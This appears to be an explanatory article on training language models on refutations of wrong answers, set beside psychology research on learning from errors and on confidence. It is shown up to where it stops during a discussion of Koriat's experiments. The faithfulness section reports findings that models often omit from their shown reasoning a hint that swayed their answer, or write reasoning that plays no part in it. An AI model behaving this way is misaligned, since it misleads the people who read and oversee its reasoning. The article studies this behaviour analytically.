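# Training language models on explanations of why wrong answers are wrong

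## What is trained, and how the effects are measured

Developers usually teach a language model to answer questions by training it on right answers, often together with the reasoning that leads to them. Some researchers also train it on *refutations*, which explain why a particular wrong answer is wrong. These researchers hope that the model's stated reasoning will more closely reflect what determines its answers, that its confidence will better match its accuracy, and that plausible wrong answers will mislead it less often.

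A *refutation* is a text that explains why an answer is wrong. Training can show a model a wrong answer, or penalise it for giving one, without including a refutation. A *rejected answer* is a wrong answer that the training data marks as wrong or as worse than another.

### From next tokens to reasoning

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. During pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. This reduces the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the token and about 4.6 if it gave the token a 1% chance. *Fine-tuning*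 continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually counting the loss only on the tokens of the desired reply and using the question as context.

In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, point out that this text can serve as a notepad, because the model re-reads the question and its own text at every new token. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that a few worked examples, or the words "Let's think step by step", were enough to elicit this reasoning and improve results on complex tasks.

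The running example is a question from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers that *Decoding Stumpers* (2023) traces to work by Frederick in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents. The tempting answer, 10 cents, is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

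When Hagendorff and his co-authors gave people 150 new questions of this type, people gave the right answer 38% of the time and the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time. The bat-and-ball question is no longer hard for the best models. In *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), where models answered as simulated people, GPT-5.6 Sol gave one tempting answer in 2,400. Claude Sonnet 5 gave tempting answers a quarter to a third of the time, depending on the test, but most disappeared when the experimenters turned off its reasoning, which suggests that it was imitating human error.

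### Five ways to train on one question

The table shows what a training example could look like under five kinds of supervision. The question comes first in every row, and the loss excludes it.

| Supervision | Further text the model only reads | Tokens that training acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | None | "The answer is 5 cents." |
| Answer with rationale | None | "Call the ball's price x. The bat costs x + $1.00, so 2x + $1.00 = $1.10 and x = $0.05. The answer is 5 cents." |
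| Bare penalty | None | "The answer is 10 cents." (the model's own output, with a score of 0) |
| Refutation the model must write | None | "10 cents is wrong: the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The answer is 5 cents." |
| Refutation the model only reads | "10 cents is wrong: the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20." | "The answer is 5 cents." |

**Answer-only training** minimizes −log p(answer | question). *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al., 2026) uses this loss for a single answer token. The loss already works against the tempting wrong answer, so a refutation has to add something beyond that. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of the correct answer, "5", lowers that of the other answers. The gradient lowers each wrong answer's score in proportion to its current probability.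 If the model gives "10" a 70% chance, most of the reduction falls on "10".

**Answer with rationale.** A *rationale* is a text that gives reasons for an answer. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual recipe, which maximises the probability of the rationale followed by the answer. The loss is the sum of −log p(rationale | question) and −log p(answer | question, rationale). Because the rationale already contains "x = $0.05", the answer tokens are easy to predict and add almost nothing to the loss, so almost all the learning concerns how to write the rationale.

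**Bare penalty.** The model produces its own answers and a program scores them, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In group relative policy optimisation, a common method, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets an advantage, A = (r − m) / σ, where r is its score, m is the group's mean score and σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. If two of eight answers are "5 cents", which is right, and six are "10 cents", the mean is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A wrong answer of "40 dollars" would get the same advantage as "10 cents". Training raises the probability of every token in the right outputs and lowers it in the wrong ones, including any reasoning the model wrote before its answer. If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

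When the model must write the refutation itself, the loss has the same form as for a rationale, and every token of the refutation contributes to it. A refutation written before the answer can influence that answer directly, but one written after it can affect only later answers, through changes to the parameters. Because the example refutation begins with the wrong answer, "10 cents", training on it could in principle have the unwanted effect of making the model more likely to write those words right after the question.

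**Refutation the model only reads.** The loss is −log p(answer | question, refutation). The refutation's tokens are excluded from the loss, but they affect the probabilities of the answer that follows. The model learns to use a refutation without learning to write one, and the benefit has to carry over to questions that come without one. Leaving tokens out of the loss is routine. For instance, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on its explanations and left the preceding decision as context.

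A text that argues for 10 cents as if it were right is a different kind of text, called a *counterfactual rationale*. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) gives the typical example: the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 leaves 10 cents for the ball. This argument reads smoothly, and an automatic scorer may well rate it highly.

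### Faithfulness

Most papers lead with accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Accuracy can rise even when the written reasoning has no effect on the answers. For example, a model may write out the algebra for the bat-and-ball problem and correctly answer 5 cents. But the problem is famous and its solution was probably in the training data, so the answer may have been determined before the model wrote any algebra.

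Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They warn that a system trained on written explanations will produce explanations that are above all plausible, with no guarantee that they are faithful. A model trained to write refutations will presumably write good ones, but their quality is not evidence that they play any part in its answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and their indirect measures rest on different assumptions.

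One common test alters the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes with it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots. In the bat-and-ball problem, an experimenter could change "2x + $1.00 = $1.10" to "2x + $1.00 = $1.30" and let the model continue. An answer of 15 cents means that the answer depends on the written steps. An answer of 5 cents suggests that the model reached it without using them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) stresses that only an intervention like this can reveal such a shortcut, since the unaltered transcript looks the same whether or not the model used the steps.

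The model may also reach 5 cents by noticing the planted mistake and fixing it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, therefore sort the outcomes into silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation. They change one step, delete the text after it and make the model continue from there. Bypass and self-correction were hard to tell apart. Among continuations that did not propagate the error, the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the judge model. But two human annotators agreed in all 500 cases on whether the error had propagated.

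If training on refutations teaches a model why certain steps fail, the model should correct planted mistakes more often, and a crude version of the test would then score it as less faithful. Jia and Mu found that errors propagate far more on tasks that are hard for the model, so training that only makes the questions easier for it could also lower its score.

The other common test adds a hint to the question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) examines a version in which the experimenter first records the model's normal answer, then adds a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by a different option. The test counts only cases where the model switches to the hinted option. If the model switches from 5 cents to 10, the test scores its reasoning as faithful if it mentions the professor and unfaithful if it offers some arithmetic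 without mentioning the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava object that an omission may show only that the explanation is incomplete, since any short text leaves out most of what happened in the computation. When they drew many samples per question, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. For hints placed in metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts made little difference. The objection is fair but limited, because someone who reads a single transcript gains little from what fifteen others would have contained. The result also depends on which text the experimenter reads. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, found that models often acknowledge a hint in their preliminary reasoning but omit it from the answer they show the user.

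Cheah and colleagues address a different loophole, where a model could pass by mentioning every hint, whether or not it had any effect. They reward the model for mentioning an inserted hint only when it changed the decision, and for leaving it out otherwise.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for either test. Lanham and colleagues found little correlation across tasks between how much reasoning improved accuracy and how much the answer depended on that reasoning. Hagendorff and colleagues give an example of accuracy gained through a surface rule. In one type of question, the model must work out how long 4 people need to tailor 4 jackets if 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours. Repeating the duration in the text gives the right answer. Two solved examples in the prompt raised an older model's accuracy on such questions from 2% to 92%.

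### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to measure confidence. Researchers can take the probability of the answer's tokens, ask the model to state a number, or sample many answers and see how often they agree. These methods can give different results for the same model, so researchers should say which one they used when they make a claim about calibration.

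The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts N answers into M groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is the m-th group, acc(Bₘ) is the share of its answers that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. For example, if a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets six right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30. If it gives another ten with 60% confidence and also gets six right, the gap is zero. The ECE over all twenty answers is (10/20 × 0.30) + (10/20 × 0) = 0.15.

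If the model instead gets nine right in the 90% group, with every confidence level unchanged, accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the ECE drops to zero, even though the model assigns confidence exactly as before. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy mechanically in this way, by raising accuracy. A more accurate model can also have worse calibration. In one comparison by Yaldiz and colleagues, the more accurate of two trained models had over three times the ECE of the other. Any kind of fine-tuning may harm calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that pretrained models tend to be fairly well calibrated on next tokens and that later training tends to make their calibration worse.

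ECE does not measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If the model had given 60% confidence to all twenty of the original answers, twelve of which were right, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for finding the mistakes. Many papers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. AUROC is 0.5 in both versions of the example, which is no better than chance. Training on refutations might well lower a model's confidence in all its answers, which would reduce the ECE of an overconfident model without improving its ability to tell when it is wrong.

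### Trap resistance

A *distractor* is a wrong option written to look plausible in a multiple-choice question. A good distractor reflects a specific mistake. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of students' answers, gives the example of 1/2 + 1/3, where students who add the numerators and denominators separately choose 2/5. Test designers have a rule of thumb, cited in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), that about 5% or more of examinees should choose a working distractor, except on very easy questions.

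*Trap resistance* is the ability to avoid a wrong answer that is designed or known to be tempting. A useful measure, which should be reported alongside accuracy, is the share of errors that fall on the most tempting wrong option. Suppose a model answers the bat-and-ball question 100 times, with options of 5, 10, 15 and 20 cents, and makes 40 errors, 30 of them on 10 cents. The share is 75%, whereas errors spread evenly over the three wrong options would give 33%. Suppose that after training the model makes 10 errors, 9 of them on 10 cents. Accuracy has risen from 60% to 90%, but the share has also risen, from 75% to 90%. The model chooses 10 cents less often than before, but training reduced the other errors by a larger proportion than the one it was meant to address.

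A model's accuracy reveals little about how often its errors are the tempting wrong answers. In experiments on older models by Hagendorff and colleagues, two versions of GPT-3, Babbage and Curie, each got 15% of the questions right. Tempting answers made up less than 6% of Babbage's errors and about a quarter of Curie's. A larger related model got only 5% right, and 84% of its errors were tempting answers. A model has to understand a question reasonably well before the tempting answer can mislead it.

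Researchers can choose the "strongest" distractor in advance, from the design of the question or from human data. Human data seem a reasonable guide, since *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) found that models, when wrong, chose the students' most common wrong answer more than half the time. Researchers can also count the models' own errors and take the most common wrong answer, as *ADAGE* (2026), a test built on proverbs, does. This raises the share of errors expected to fall on the strongest distractor by chance. If two models err at random among three distractors, they agree a third of the time, giving a share of 100%, and otherwise split, giving 50%, so the average is 67%. *ADAGE* treats shares above 50% as a sign of shared weaknesses, which follows only if random errors would have given a lower share. *FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the better comparison,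 against a random baseline computed for each question, and still finds that models' errors on hard finance questions cluster strongly.

Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, measure the spread of wrong answers by its entropy, which is highest when errors fall evenly on all distractors and zero when they all fall on one. They compare this entropy with the value for random guessing. On a physics test, most of the wrong answers to the questions with the most concentrated errors matched a misconception that earlier interviews with students had documented.

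Clustering can also come from a model's preference for one option letter. The smallest model in *ADAGE* chose option D 89.6% of the time, whatever D contained. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026) therefore separates the letter a model picks from the kind of error it makes. Shuffling the options largely controls for this preference. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) turned the 150 questions of Hagendorff and colleagues into four-option items that each included the tempting answer, and presented every item with its options in four different orders.

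### What a clean test needs

Adding a refutation to a training example makes the example longer, gives the model more text to compute over, and introduces the rejected answer and some extra arithmetic. If the trained model then does better than one trained on answers alone, any of these changes could be responsible.

Zhu and colleagues faced the same problem with ordinary rationales, which lowered accuracy on 11 of their 18 tasks. When they replaced each rationale with a blank sequence of equal length and trained again, performance returned to the level of answer-only training. The drop was therefore caused by the meaning of the rationales, not by their format or the extra computation.

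A clean test of refutations would hold fixed the questions, the target answers and the length of the added passage, and vary only what the passage contains. For the bat and ball, the passages might be:

- "10 cents is wrong: the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20."
- "10 cents is wrong: many people give that answer when they first read the question."
- "5 cents is right: the bat would cost $1.05 and the total would be $1.10."

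The passage about what many people answer names the rejected answer and marks it as wrong without giving a reason. If training on it works as well as training on the true refutation, the reason contributed nothing. The check on 5 cents contains the same arithmetic but no wrong answer. If training on that passage works equally well, the model benefited from more worked mathematics, not from the refutation. A real experiment would match the passages token by token and run the comparison separately for refutations the model writes and refutations it only reads, because the loss is computed on different tokens in each case.

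Training with a bare penalty does not fit this design because there is no passage to vary. In penalty training, the model also writes its own training text, so the examples differ from run to run. Comparing refutations with penalties can show that one whole procedure works better than another on the same questions, but not how much the explanation contributes.

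## Students who study and explain wrong answers

Psychologists asked children to explain wrong answers long before anyone trained a language model on refutations, and some researchers who train models on critiques cite human learning as their inspiration. A few of the experiments on children come close to isolating the effect of explaining, because every child sees the same wrong answer and learns that it is wrong, but only some have to explain why.

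### Siegler's experiments

Robert Siegler, a developmental psychologist then at Carnegie Mellon University, began with number conservation. An experimenter lays out two rows with equal numbers of counters, spreads one row out, and asks whether one row now has more. Many five-year-olds choose the longer row.

In 1995 Siegler compared three groups of five-year-olds on such problems. One group gave answers and got feedback. A second group also explained their own answers before getting feedback. A third group gave an answer, heard the correct one, and were then asked, "How do you think I knew that?" Siegler (2003), in *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education*, argues that this question makes children work out the logic for themselves without spending time on wrong approaches.

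The children who explained the experimenter's answers later solved substantially more transfer problems, which differ from the ones practised, than the children who explained their own. Explaining their own answers gave children no advantage over feedback alone. Those answers were often wrong, so the children were often justifying mistakes, as a counterfactual rationale does. Kuhn and Katz (2009) later found that middle-school students who explained their own predictions about an experiment, many of them mistaken, became less successful at making claims based on evidence than students who explained nothing.

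Knowing which answer is wrong seems to matter a good deal for learning. Siegler describes another experiment, with Ellis and Klahr, in which fifth graders decided which of two decimals, such as .239 and .47, was bigger. Children who worked with a partner learned more than children who worked alone, but only if the experimenter told them which answer was right.

No group in the 1995 study explained why a wrong answer was wrong. Siegler added that condition in an experiment published in 2002, which used mathematical equality problems such as 3 + 5 = 4 + __. The answer is 4, but children who read the equals sign as an instruction to add the numbers before it write 8, and children who add all the numbers write 12. Siegler randomly assigned children to explain both why right answers were right and why wrong answers were wrong, to explain only why right answers were right, or to solve the problems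 and get feedback.

Children who explained both right and wrong answers learned more than children who explained only right ones, and they did much better on problems that looked different from those they had practised. Siegler reports the direction of these results but no scores. He adds that students also explain both kinds of answer in classrooms in Japan, where mathematics achievement is high, though this is only an association.

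Siegler and Chen (2008) found the same pattern with water displacement. How far a submerged object raises the water depends on its volume, but it is easy to assume that it depends on weight. Children predicted an outcome and then watched what happened. Some explained only the correct outcome, while others also explained why a common wrong prediction was wrong. The children who explained both did best on transfer.

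Neither experiment isolates the effect of explaining why a wrong answer is wrong. Children who explain both answers explain more than children who explain one, and they also spend time looking at an answer that the experimenter has marked as wrong. Ball, Hoyle and Towse (2010) dealt with part of this problem by comparing children who explained only wrong examples with children who explained only right ones. Explaining the wrong examples led to more transfer.

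### A closer test with young children

Stone, Fish and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Worked Examples in Supporting Early Math Learning*, held more constant. They showed 201 children aged four to six two videos of an adult sharing eight toy frogs with a stuffed panda. One adult took turns correctly, one frog at a time. The other skipped a turn while still counting aloud and later moved two frogs at once, so both videos ended in an equal split. The experimenter asked every child which adult had made a mistake and corrected any child who chose wrongly.

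The conditions differed only after this point. 68 children explained what the careful adult had done right, 63 explained what the other adult had done wrong, and the remaining 70 named the colours of the adults' shirts. After a second round with twelve toys, the children shared out stickers themselves, first between two recipients and then among three.

The conditions differed clearly on only one of the six sharing trials, the hardest, where children had to divide 15 stickers among three recipients. The researchers added up how far each recipient's pile was from five stickers. The average total was 1.14 for children who had named shirt colours, 0.52 for those who had explained the correct method and 0.30 for those who had explained the mistake. The difference between the two explaining groups was not statistically significant. Six-year-olds gained nothing, probably because they could already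 do the task.

All the children had seen the mistake and knew it was wrong, so that knowledge cannot explain the gain over the group asked about shirt colour. But explaining the correct method helped about as much as explaining the error. In the bat-and-ball example, this would mean that a worked check of 5 cents helps as much as a refutation of 10 cents. Both kinds of explanation may have helped simply by keeping the children's attention on the procedure, whereas a question about shirts draws it away.

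Stone and colleagues suggest, however, that only the children who noticed the error and could describe it benefited from it. When children shared 12 stickers between two recipients, those in the mistake group who had described how the adult shared were off by 0.09 on average, against 0.93 for those who had mentioned only the outcome or something else. In the group that explained the correct method, describing the procedure made no significant difference. It is also possible that the more able children both spotted the error and shared more accurately.

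### Why explaining an error might help

Siegler bases his explanation on his overlapping waves theory, which he sets out in *Microgenetic studies of self-explanation*, the chapter that reports the 2002 experiment. He argues that children keep several methods at once, rather than replacing each method with a better one, as an older account of development held. The same first grader, given the same sum on different occasions, may count from one, count up from the larger number or recall the answer. Children still use slower methods for years after mastering faster ones.

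This mixture includes wrong methods. Siegler gives the example of a boy who worked out 307 − 182 as 285. He reversed 0 − 8 in the middle column to 8 − 0, and he did something similar whenever the top number contained a zero. Learning the correct procedure does not erase the faulty one, so a child like this can still fall back on it.

According to a summary of the theory by LearnLab, a research centre for the science of learning, improvement therefore requires both weakening incorrect knowledge and constructing and strengthening correct knowledge. Explaining why right answers are right only strengthens correct knowledge, while explaining why wrong answers are wrong gives the child a reason to stop using the method that produced them, and ideally shows which features of a problem make that method fail.

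The theory also predicts when refutations should fail. LearnLab's *Corrective self-explanation* warns that students who learn to reject their method without learning a replacement will either flounder or go back to the method they know is wrong. A refutation that only explains why 10 cents is wrong would leave a student in that position.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Training a model on "5 cents" already makes "10 cents" less likely on that question, so a separate step to weaken the wrong answer seems less necessary than it does for a child. To be worth adding, refutations would have to help on other questions, where the model could still follow whatever procedure produced "10 cents".

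The theory also doesn't fit all the evidence from children. Rittle-Johnson (2006) taught equality problems to 85 children, with or without direct instruction and with or without prompts to explain right and wrong answers. Explaining helped children learn and remember a correct procedure and apply it to new problems, whether or not they had received instruction. It did not improve their scores on a separate measure of conceptual knowledge, which understanding why an answer is wrong should improve.

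Explaining also takes time that a child could spend on something else. In an experiment with 159 children in second to fourth grade, DeCaro and Rittle-Johnson (2012) gave the comparison group extra equality problems to solve. The children prompted to explain learned no more than those given extra practice. McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2013) made a similar comparison and found that explaining helped more on only some outcomes. An experiment that compares explaining with doing nothing extra is therefore likely to overestimate the value of explaining.

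### Three meta-analyses

A meta-analysis pools many experiments by converting their results to a common scale. Here the scale is Hedges' g, the difference between the average scores of two groups, divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups and adjusted slightly for small samples:

g = [1 − 3 / (4N − 9)] × (M₁ − M₂) / S

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, S is the pooled standard deviation and N is the total number of students. Suppose 20 students who studied wrong answers average 66 points on a test, 20 others average 60, and the standard deviation is 15. The difference is 0.40 standard deviations, and the adjustment reduces this to g = 0.39. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average student who studied wrong answers scores higher than about 65% of the other group.

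Three recent meta-analyses include research on teaching with wrong answers or misconceptions. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) pools experiments in which students studied someone else's mistakes. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) covers solutions written out step by step, whether correct or not. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) covers texts that state a common misconception, identify it as wrong and give the correct account.

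| Meta-analysis | What students studied | What the comparison group did | Average g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alemdag and colleagues | Solutions with a mistake | Studied correct solutions, or solved problems | 0.136 (177 effects, 42 papers) |
| Barbieri and colleagues | Correct solutions, incorrect ones or both | Typically solved problems | 0.48 (181 effects, 55 studies) |
| Danielson and colleagues | Refutation text | Read a text on the same content without a refutation | 0.37 for accurate beliefs (222 effects, 67 studies) |

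An earlier meta-analysis of refutation texts (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) found an average effect of 0.41 across 44 comparisons with 3,869 readers, so the figure for these texts looks fairly stable. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages in the table come to about 2, 7 and 5.5 points.

Barbieri and colleagues found larger effects for correct examples alone than for incorrect examples, whether or not the incorrect ones were paired with correct ones. They also found that prompting students to explain the examples reduced the effect. Alemdag and colleagues, however, found that students learned more from erroneous examples when they had to explain the error, or received an explanation of it, than when nobody explained it.

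### Why the averages differ

Part of the gap probably comes from the comparison groups. If correct examples teach well, students who study them are hard to outperform, and Alemdag and colleagues included many comparisons with such students. Suppose, for illustration, that correct examples beat problem-solving by 0.5 and erroneous examples beat it by 0.3. Erroneous examples would then lose to correct ones by 0.2. If two thirds of the comparisons were with problem-solving and a third were with correct examples, the average would be (2/3 × 0.3) − (1/3 × 0.2) = 0.13, almost exactly what they found. Both meta-analyses can therefore be right, and erroneous examples can be useful but still worse than correct ones. The averages are compatible with this account but do not confirm it.

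A weak comparison group cannot explain the benefit of refutation texts. Danielson and colleagues included only experiments whose control text covered the same information as the refutation text. Both groups could learn the right answer, but the group that also read about the wrong one did better.

Refutation texts differ in that an expert explains the error, so the reader does not have to find it or work out what is wrong with it. Students who write their own explanations often struggle to produce good ones. Prompting students to explain worked well in an experiment by Brown and Kane (1988), where only 2 of the 21 children who were prompted failed to give a reasonable explanation, and both also failed to transfer what they had learned. In several experiments where prompting did not beat an expert's explanation, many learners gave one-sided or mistaken explanations.

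That would account for the weak effect of erroneous examples, but the evidence is mixed. Wittwer and Renkl (2010) pooled six studies that compared students' own explanations of worked examples with an expert's, and found no difference on average. Alemdag and colleagues found that both kinds of explanation helped with erroneous examples. Barbieri and colleagues found harm from prompts by comparing different studies, not by randomly assigning students to explain or not. Researchers who use incorrect examples may well be more inclined to add prompts, since it is odd to give a student a mistake without an explanation. If so, the lower effects of incorrect examples and of prompts could partly come from the same studies.

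Prior knowledge also matters, at least when students have to do the explaining. Große and Renkl (2007) and Yeh and colleagues (2010) found that students who already knew enough about the subject did better when they explained both correct and incorrect solutions than when they explained only correct ones. Weaker students had trouble finding the error, and LearnLab notes that in Große and Renkl's work they found the explaining difficult unless someone highlighted the step containing the error. Stone and colleagues expected older children to gain more from the mistake and younger children to gain more from the correct method, but they did not find this difference.

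Danielson and colleagues tested whether 26 features of the texts, readers and experiments changed the effect of refutation texts, and none reliably did. Background knowledge may matter less when the text points out the error, though a null result in a meta-analysis is weak evidence for that. The effects varied between studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.33 (variance 0.11). If the true effects are normally distributed around 0.37, roughly one study in eight would have a true effect below zero, and nobody has identified which.

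Refutation texts may also look more effective than they are, because students are usually tested on the belief that the text has just corrected. It is harder to improve scores on a mathematics test by telling students something, because they have to solve new problems.

Overall, the evidence favours explanations that someone else supplies and that state the correct account as well as the error. The model training described earlier is closer to studying such explanations than to Siegler's experiments, in which children had to come up with the reason themselves. Even a model that has to write the refutation learns to reproduce a text that already exists.

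### What a refutation text adds

The comparison behind the gain of about 0.37 standard deviations does not isolate the effect of giving readers a reason why an answer is wrong. Danielson and colleagues describe three usual components of the texts: they state the misconception, indicate that it is incorrect, and give the correct information, often with a supporting explanation. A text can meet this description without saying why anyone should reject the misconception, for example by saying "many people believe that vaccines cause autism, but this is false" and then describing what vaccines do.

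Kendeou and O'Brien's Knowledge Revision Components framework, one theory of how the texts work, gives only a modest role to the reason a misconception is wrong. It assumes that information in long-term memory stays there, so a reader cannot erase a misconception but can make the correct idea more likely to come to mind. When a text mentions the two close together, both become active and compete, and the correct idea can become the stronger one if it is well explained. On this view, the text has to mention the misconception because otherwise the reader might learn the correct fact without connecting it to the belief it should replace.

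Theories of conceptual change put more weight on dissatisfaction. They hold that people give up an idea when they see that it fails, and a refutation is meant to show them that it does. A clean test of the kind described earlier could distinguish between the theories, but the averages above cannot, because they combine texts that explain why an idea is wrong with texts that only say it is wrong.

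### Remembering the wrong answer

Students who see a wrong answer may remember it and forget that it was wrong. Psychologists call this the negative suggestion effect. In Roediger and Marsh (2005), students who had taken multiple-choice tests later recalled some of the wrong options as if they were true.

James and Storm (2025), in *Sorry, Am I Intruding?*, measured how often students later gave false answers they had seen in true/false questions. They ran three experiments, with 128, 140 and 140 undergraduates. The students read passages about Joan of Arc and Machu Picchu, and took a true/false test before reading one passage and after reading the other. One false statement was that Joan took a vow of silence, when in the passage it was a vow of chastity. After a five-minute break and a puzzle, students completed sentences such as "Joan of Arc took a vow of ____".

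The experiments differed in the feedback students got after each true/false question. In one, they got none. In another, they saw whether the statement was true or false. In the last, they also saw the correct fact.

| Feedback on the statement | False answer recalled, test after reading | False answer recalled, test before reading | Correct fact recalled after a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
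| None | 19% | 13% | 50% |
| "The correct answer is FALSE" | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| "FALSE", plus the correct fact | 4% | 2% | 74% |

When the true/false test had not covered a fact, students gave the false answer only 2% to 3% of the time. Seeing a false statement after reading therefore raised the rate by about 16 percentage points. Simply marking the statement as false removed little of that increase, but showing students the correct fact removed nearly all of it. Showing the correct fact also raised correct recall to 74%, as high as for facts the students had seen stated correctly.

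These numbers should be compared with care because each kind of feedback was tested in a separate experiment. The first took place in a laboratory, the second mostly online, and the third entirely online. The drop from 19% to 15% is small enough to come from such differences, but the drop to 4% is harder to explain this way. Even so, "Joan took a vow of chastity" tells students what to put in place of the error without telling them why it is an error, and for a fact like this there may be no further reason to give. The experiments therefore show that giving students a replacement helps, but they don't test refutation in the strict sense.

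Students also recalled more false answers when they took the test after reading the passage than when they took it before, even though they judged the statements more accurately after reading. This may be partly because the false statement was the last thing they had read on the subject. But James and Storm doubt that this fully explains the gap, because a small one remained when the correct fact came last. They suggest that people tested before reading know they are guessing, so they treat the statements with more suspicion.

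Refutation texts repeat a misconception to every reader, including those who have never heard of it. In the meta-analysis by Danielson and colleagues, people who read refutation texts held inaccurate beliefs less strongly afterwards than people who read ordinary texts (g = −0.38). Only ten studies measured this, but the result suggests that repeating the misconception does no harm on average when the correct account follows.

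Explaining can also lead people to overgeneralize. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) asked people to explain why examples belonged to a category when the rule for the category had exceptions. The explainers were more likely than people who only thought aloud to overlook the exceptions and apply the rule to everything. In the same way, a student who has explained why one tempting answer is wrong might come to distrust similar answers that are right.

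### What the experiments measured

Nearly all of these results are test scores, and students often took the tests soon after the lesson. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues (2017) pooled experiments on prompted explanation in mathematics and recommended asking learners to explain why common misconceptions are wrong. They also found little evidence that prompts to explain work in ordinary classrooms or that the benefits last. Danielson and colleagues also looked for effects on emotions and attitudes and found none that differed reliably from zero.

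Trap resistance is the best studied of these effects. The false answers that James and Storm counted are specific, tempting errors, and so are the inaccurate beliefs in the refutation studies. Most of the mathematics experiments report how many problems students solved, so it is unclear whether students who still made errors gave the answer that the lesson was meant to discredit.

Few of these studies deal with confidence. DeCaro and Rittle-Johnson found that children who tried the problems before the lesson, instead of after it, became better at judging their own competence, but this benefit did not come from explaining. Koriat and colleagues studied confidence directly by asking people to write down reasons against an answer before saying how sure they were.

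The researchers treated children's explanations as a way to learn or a sign of understanding, and did not test whether the explanations were faithful, meaning that they matched how the children reached their answers. A child might correctly explain why 8 is wrong in 3 + 5 = 4 + __ and then solve the next problem by trying numbers until both sides match. Lanham and colleagues planted mistakes in the middle of a language model's reasoning to see whether its answer changed, but an experimenter can't easily do this with a child.

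## Writing reasons against an answer before stating confidence

People are usually surer of their answers than they should be. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, cite earlier experiments in which people were right only about 75% of the time when they were 90% confident, and about 80% of the time when they were certain. They suspected that people look for evidence for the answer they already favour and neglect the evidence against it. If so, making people write down the evidence against their answer should bring their confidence closer to their accuracy.

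### Reasons for and against both answers

In the first experiment, 73 paid volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For one set of ten questions, they simply chose an option and stated a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. For each question in a second set of ten, before choosing an option and stating their confidence, they wrote reasons for and against each option in a two-by-two table and rated the strength of every reason from 1 to 7. A reason could be a fact, a vague memory or a gut feeling. Nobody told the volunteers which answers were right.

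Five people used the probability scale wrongly or left gaps, so the results come from the other 68.

| Measure | Ordinary questions | After filling in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Calibration score | 0.022 | 0.005 |

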